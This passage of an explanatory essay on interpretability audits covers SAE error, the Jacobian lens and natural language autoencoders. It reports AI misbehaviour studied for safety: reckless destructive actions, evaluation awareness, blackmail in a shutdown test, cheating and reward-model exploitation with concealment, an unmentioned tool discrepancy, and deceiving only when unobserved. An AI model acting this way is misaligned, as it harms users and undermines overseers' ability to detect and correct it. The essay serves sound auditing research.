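SAEs provide much longer lists than people could write, but they still reconstruct activations imperfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, which is the difference between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction. They expected some of it to come from features the SAE had not learned. If an SAE lacks a feature with direction *a*, its error on each input includes *za*, where *z* is the amount of that feature. A linear map could read *z* from the activations and return *za*, so missing features should make the error linearly predictable.

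They tested this on SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. They then divided the error into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as SAEs grow and learn more features.
- **Linear error** is the rest of what a linear map can predict, which they expect to remain even in very large SAEs.
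- **Nonlinear error** is what a linear map cannot predict.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Enlarging the dictionary therefore seems to reduce only part of the reconstruction error. The boundary between absent features and linear error is less certain, because it depends on extrapolating the trend to SAEs larger than any tested.

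The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained one new SAE on the linear error of an existing SAE and another on its nonlinear error, and found modest differences. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear error and 59 percent of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the features from the linear error were about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

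An SAE's training text also affects what it misses. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite this case as a reason to train SAEs on narrower subjects. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a published collection trained on general text.

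The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. They also left less linear error, so their total error was smaller and a larger share of it was nonlinear. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while many of the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text concerned words such as "often" and "get". This is good evidence that a general SAE omits features a specialist would want. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. Explained variance cannot establish that, for the same reason as in the file-copying example. An auditor also has to choose the domain in advance, which is difficult when nobody expects the behaviour.

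### One dominant direction

Reported figures for explained variance can also be misleading because many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. A single direction can then account for nearly all the variance in a layer. If it accounts for 99.9 percent and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.97 percent of the total.

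In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the unexplained share fell by about a third. In the other models they tested, it fell by less than 5 percent.

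The problem affects only some published SAEs. For Gemma Scope and the Llama SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, the unexplained share was only 2 to 5 percent higher outside the dominant direction than overall, so how they divided the error is probably still valid. For an unfiltered collection of Qwen SAEs, the share outside that direction was typically 99 times higher than overall, though most of the difference disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme activations.

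### Replacing activations with their reconstruction

A more direct test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The usual score is

1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

so 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting every activation in the layer to zero. Recent scores are high. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports .991 to .993 for three kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B, and .984 to .985 on a stricter measure that compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

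Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that these scores look better than they are. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of .992 means the loss has risen by .08. Small increases in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

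The score is also an average. If leaving out the coordinate for copying files raised the loss by 5 on one input in a thousand, the average loss would rise by only .005, and the score would be .9995.

Explained variance does not predict this kind of damage well. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Allowing more features to be active hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The damage was also much greater in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, even though explained variance remained substantial almost everywhere.

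Loss can improve even when the reconstruction is inaccurate. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lowered its loss by .20, while reconstructions from two other SAEs with the same number of active features raised it by .10 and .11. A model that predicts better with reconstructed activations is no longer computing the same thing, so an auditor should compare the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction, as well as the losses.

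Some researchers avoid the damage by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into Gemma-2-2B, computes each SAE's error on the original input, and keeps that error fixed while changing the features. Before any features are changed, the model's output on that input is identical to its output without the SAEs, just as Steerling-8B's residual channel preserved its output. But the fixed error contains everything the SAE missed, so changing the features cannot affect that information.

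### Concept frustration

None of these measures indicates which concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of a missing concept in the relationships between the named ones. Its example is a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes each place by its distances from the North and South Poles. Getting closer to one pole normally means getting farther from the other. But going deep below the surface brings the traveller closer to both, which makes no sense to the traveller without a concept of depth.

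The method compares two named concepts with a third direction that has no name. It gives each pair a similarity between −1 and 1, and the three are frustrated if the product of the three similarities is negative. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are frustrated because each pair has a similarity of −.5, so every arrow opposes both of the others. The score for the two named concepts is the product of their similarities to the unnamed direction, which is .25 in this example. The method reports the highest score among all unnamed directions that make the three frustrated.

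The named directions come from a concept bottleneck model and the unnamed ones from an SAE trained on the same activations. To measure similarity, Parisini and colleagues train another classifier on the task. Two directions count as similar if moving along either one changes this classifier's prediction in the same way, on average, over inputs where the classifier is fairly uncertain.

Their theory generalises the refusal example, where a regression on c gave a coefficient of 1.6 or .4 depending on how c and r were correlated. If the model refuses whenever y is positive, someone who knows only c can predict its answer 85 percent of the time when the correlation is .6 but only 65 percent of the time when it is −.6, while someone who knows both c and r can always predict it. In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models, but ordinary classifiers did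 equally well whether the missing concepts opposed the named ones or reinforced them. The frustration score was higher in the datasets built to contain frustration, but a version based on ordinary angles did not reliably distinguish those datasets from the others.

They then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. The other was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In each case they left out the third concept, measured the frustration between the other two, and then trained a new model with all three. Adding the missing concept lowered the frustration score in both tasks (p = .0488).

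This is weak evidence that the method would help an auditor. The researchers had chosen the third concept because its correlations with the other two were frustrated, so they did not test whether the method can find an omission nobody knows about. The p-values are only just below .05 and come from ten overlapping training sets, so they are less reliable than p-values from ten independent experiments.

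The method's similarity measure also limits it. On any single input, moving along a direction either raises or lowers the classifier's prediction. If two named concepts have opposite effects, a third direction must agree with one and disagree with the other, so the three cannot be frustrated. Frustration appears only when we average over inputs on which the classifier responds to different directions. A linear classifier responds to the same direction everywhere, so it would give a score of 0 however incomplete the list of concepts was. The best possible classifier for the artificial datasets does too, so the differences in score on those datasets must come from imperfections in the trained classifiers.

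Even in principle, an omitted concept causes frustration only if it conflicts with at least two named ones. The coordinate for copying files was independent of every named concept, so it would cause no frustration for the method to detect.

### Searching the remainder

Several of these methods can also search for missing features without labels. Yeh and colleagues, for example, look for directions that raise the completeness score and respond to similar-looking parts of the input. They tested this on images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct answers. People shown examples of each direction found all five shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 when the directions came from principal components and 3.0 when they came from an earlier concept-discovery method.

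| Method | What it finds most easily | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new SAE on the error | Frequent, strong features that the first SAE missed | Rare or weak features |
| Train an SAE on specialised text | Features common in that text | Behaviour that the text does not elicit |
| Search for completeness | Features that affect one chosen task | Features that matter only to other tasks |
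| Measure frustration | Features that conflict with two named concepts | Features independent of the named concepts |

An auditor could also search for inputs instead of directions, by deleting the remainder and ranking inputs by how much the model's output changes. Inputs on which the model copies files would rank near the top, even though the coordinate responsible has almost no variance. This works only if the sample contains such an input. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand inputs, we would expect five cases in a random sample of 5,000. If it occurs once in a million, the sample has a 99.5 percent chance of containing none.

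Researchers can find an important feature without being able to say what it represents. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much removing each one damaged the model. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across whole dictionaries, important features were slightly more reproducible than others, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results would suggest, so the lack of matches mainly affects the very top of the ranking. In one of two tests on Pythia-1.4B, descriptions of the 100 most important features had an AUROC of only .55 for predicting when those features would be active.

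Most of these features helped to reconstruct the dominant direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), and an SAE reconstructs the activation (2, 0) from two features, (1, .5) and (1, −.5). The second coordinates cancel. If we remove the first feature, the reconstruction becomes (1, −.5), so the second coordinate, which was correct, is now wrong. Removing the feature could therefore do a lot of damage even if the network has no concept that corresponds to it. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the dominant direction, the most important features became much more reproducible, and the AUROC for Pythia-1.4B rose to .73.

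Other features may be real but hard to interpret. Lampinen gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is orderly, but the patterns in the encrypted numbers reveal little about it.

A simpler difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on other features. Suppose a model misbehaves when either a named concept or an unnamed feature is present, but not both, and each is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other. The model then misbehaves on half of the inputs with the unnamed feature and half of those without it, so the feature's average effect is zero. Its effect appears only when a researcher separates the inputs by whether the named concept is present. With 100 named concepts, a researcher would have to make 100 such comparisons for each unnamed feature, and another 4,950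 if the effect depends on two named concepts at once.

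## What concept-based audits have found and can miss

Auditors cannot test every combination of features, so developers who audit their own models choose a few concepts in advance. When Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, it looked for concepts including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, evaluation awareness and distress, according to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card. Researchers picked SAE features for these concepts by comparing contrasting pairs of examples, and later did the same for Claude Opus 4.7. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, adds that the SAE read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features had names such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

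Anthropic flagged transcripts using a 99th-percentile threshold. If the reference set consists of similar transcripts, about 1 percent will reach the threshold on a given feature even when nothing is wrong, and nearly 5 percent will reach it on at least one of five unrelated features. The flags help people decide which transcripts to read, but counting them does not show how often a model misbehaves.

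The researchers used gradient attribution to find out which features contributed to a particular action. This method multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the outcome with respect to that feature. If a feature has a value of 3 and each extra unit raises a command's score by 0.2, the feature is credited with 0.6. The estimate assumes that the feature's effect is linear, so it can be wrong when the effect levels off.

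*Section 4a* of the same summary reports that features for rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while Mythos Preview misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The wiki jc-aiwiki.pages.dev quotes Anthropic's finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was sometimes reckless or destructive in pursuing a user's goals, and concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware its actions were transgressive.

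"Aware" is a strong word for this evidence, because a feature for rule violation might be active when the model is about to break a rule, has just read a rule, or is checking that it complies. Auditors could narrow down the cause by having the model run the same command with and without permission. A direction's name can also be a poor guide to what it does. The blogger akulakov notes that in the Mythos Preview tests, steering the model towards peaceful, relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

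### The Jacobian lens

Someone has to name each SAE feature correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a readout that starts from words instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives every token in a model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. The direction represents how strongly the activations dispose the model to say that token, immediately or later.

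A Jacobian is a table of slopes, like J in the null-space argument about steering vectors. For a given layer ℓ, the researchers compute how the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones, respond to the activations at layer ℓ. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

A language model normally turns its final activations into word scores by multiplying them by a matrix W_U. The lens normalises J_ℓ h_ℓ, multiplies the result by the same matrix, and lists the highest-scoring words.

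Averaging across contexts removes effects specific to one context. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context, while moving along another raises it by 3 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The average effect is 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so the lens detects only the first, even though the second has a larger effect in every context.

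The most informative tests concern words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing outside those two directions, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

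Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, despite the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some "8".

Other tasks did not depend on the lens directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

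The lens can also miss information that a model uses, even when it shows the same information during another task. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

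### A tenth of the variance

The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The best combination never explained more than 10 percentage points more of the variance in the activations than the same number of random directions did.

This may be a finding about how the model works. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes only a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech, so a workspace in a language model should also be small. To test whether the J-space acts as such a workspace, the researchers computed concept directions without using the lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table gives the share of swaps that worked with each part.

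| Task | J-space part's share of the direction's variance | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a question with an unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first row is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the J-lens directions for their effect on words and then measured an effect on words. The second row is better evidence, because the swapped concept is not the word the model outputs. It also shows that the remainder matters. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed, so the remainder apparently worked by adding the concept to the J-space in a later layer, and an auditor who read only the earlier layer could miss it.

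Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position had a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but removing these directions across enough layers reduced its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero.

The 10 percent could also reflect the limits of the lens. It has no single direction for "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads), because the phrase takes two tokens. Swaps of small numbers often failed, perhaps because the model calculates outside the J-space or represents numbers along directions other than those for the number words. In some layers, the network amplified certain SAE features more strongly than the J-lens directions, which the researchers take as evidence that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

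The share of variance does not show which of these explanations is right. As in the file-copying example, a network could store the rest of the activation at a third of its size and multiply it by 3 later, which would raise the J-space's share from 10 to 50 percent without changing any answers. The evidence that the J-space has a special function comes from the interventions, which cover only the tasks the researchers chose.

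The lens is more repeatable than an SAE because it doesn't start from random values, and its labels come from the vocabulary. Its list of active concepts is still not unique because, like an SAE's dictionary, it has more directions than dimensions. The researchers therefore have to assume that few directions are active at once. They also use the same vector to read a concept and to add it, which assumes that ordinary lengths and angles in activation space are meaningful.

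### Audits with the lens

In one safety test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that the executive who intends to shut it down is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and artificiality reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

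The experiment shows that these directions helped keep the model from blackmail, but it is less clear that they did so only by representing a test. The list includes "fake", "sham" and the beginning of "false", which are also words for dishonesty, so removing the directions may also have weakened the model's recognition of wrongdoing. In most runs the model still refused, typically because it considered blackmail wrong.

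The researchers also examined a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary requests for code, its readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while the readout of an untampered version contained almost no such words. These words were already common after the model was trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. An auditor who examined that earlier version would have been right to conclude that its training was unusual, but could easily have mistaken knowledge about cheating for a habit of cheating.

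A readout that shows no sign of misbehaviour is harder to interpret than one that does. The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the J-space, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might bypass it, as counting characters did.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words cannot show how concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a readout that writes paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

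‖h − ĥ‖²

The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Good reconstruction does not make a description unique. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "lion" and "tiger", and the reconstructor swapped its interpretations of them. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but every description that mentioned either animal would be wrong. This is the rotation problem again, with texts permuted instead of axes rotated.

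Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalise drift later in training, so that words keep their usual meanings. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction continued to improve. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the two models were not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

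A description can also be false even when it reconstructs an activation well. Suppose an activation is (1, 0), where the first number represents Korean royal history. With no description, the reconstructor returns (0, 0), a squared error of 1. If the description falsely names a particular Korean king and the reconstructor returns (.9, .3), the error falls to .01 + .09 = .10. The false description removes 90 percent of the error because it is about the right subject.

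Real descriptions contained many errors of this kind. One named a specific Korean chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. General themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred at several tokens. All these checks concern the model's input text, which people can inspect directly, unlike its internal reasoning.

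For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the readout changed in the expected direction. They compared tests with real use, steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from thinking it was being tested, and rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. The readout generally changed as predicted, including on tests where the model rarely wrote that it was being evaluated. This supports using the readout to compare conditions, but not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

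A transcript counted as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned an evaluation. On the blackmail test, this method found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning. If only 1 percent of the tokens in a response carry the signal, a sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60 percent of the time. Sampling is hard to avoid because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. But descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion did not mention it either, so sampling was not the only problem.

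The most direct test of NLAs as auditing tools used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on documents about invented biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Another AI model investigated it to find the cause of its behavior. According to Noqta, investigators with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs, against under 3 percent for the baselines. SAEs did not reliably help.

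This was a real improvement, because the investigators could succeed without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the tampered model, so its descriptions may have come partly from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. That would matter little to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but it would make the descriptions weaker evidence of what the model represented at a particular moment. The results also depended on the layer. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included individual biases but not reward models, whereas the output of one trained just before the midpoint did include reward models.

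### What a finding supports

A positive finding gives investigators something to check. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's description suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This discovery would have been just as useful if the NLA were a poor readout and its description had been right by chance.

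Checking can also correct an interpretation. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. A separate analysis of SAE features confirmed that the model had computed 491 before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and did not treat the word "deception" as evidence of a plan.

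To be useful in an audit, a direction has to predict something, but it need not be unique. If two directions 72 degrees apart both pick out falsified reports in new transcripts, an auditor can use either to decide which logs to examine. Auditors must disclose how many directions they tried, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number. With 100 unrelated directions that each give a false alarm 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

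How much a negative finding tells an auditor depends on how often the method detects a hidden objective when there is one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. The auditor's method detects such an objective in 15 percent of runs when it exists, and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of runs when it doesn't. A positive result raises the probability to 94 percent, but a negative result lowers it only to 46 percent. Ten negative results would lower it to 18 percent if the runs were independent, but they aren't, because they all use the same tool. If that tool reads the wrong layer, every run has the same flaw and repeating the test adds no evidence.

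Auditors can estimate the detection rate by planting hidden objectives in other models and counting how many a readout finds. A precise estimate takes many trials. Even if the readout found all 20 planted objectives, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The estimate also applies only to objectives like the planted ones, and an objective that a model developed by itself might have a different representation.

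The two kinds of claim therefore need different evidence. To judge them, readers would need an audit report to include most of the following.

| Evidence | For "we found signs of deception" | For "we found no sign of deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative directions | How many the auditors tried, and whether they chose the reported one beforehand | Results for other layers, labelling rules and types of deception |
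| Controls | False alarms on honest transcripts about similar subjects | Detection rate for known deception that the auditors did not use to build the readout |
| Retraining | Whether a new readout flags the same transcripts | Whether new readouts also find nothing, and which features appear in only some of them |
| Intervention | Effect on deception compared with random changes of equal size, and side effects | Whether the same direction controls deception in cases where the model does deceive |
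| Unexplained part | Whether something correlated with deception could have caused the reading | Its share of the activations, and its largest effects on behaviour as well as its average effect |

For a positive finding, it matters less that retraining can change the readout's direction, because the new readout can still flag the same cases. A negative finding is less certain when some features appear in only some SAEs, because the auditor's own SAE may lack others. Comparing the network with a randomised copy helps to check both kinds of finding.

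The last row is the hardest to complete for a negative finding. Auditors can measure the largest effects only on inputs they have tried, and the coordinate for copying files mattered only on rare inputs.

Developers already make broad negative claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is unknown and present across most situations. The argument draws on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how the covered models were trained. This evidence supports a negative claim better than a readout that detects nothing would on its own. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

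These two limitations could reinforce each other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. If a model deceived people only when it did not think it was being tested, a perfectly accurate deception readout could stay low throughout an evaluation because the model was being honest.
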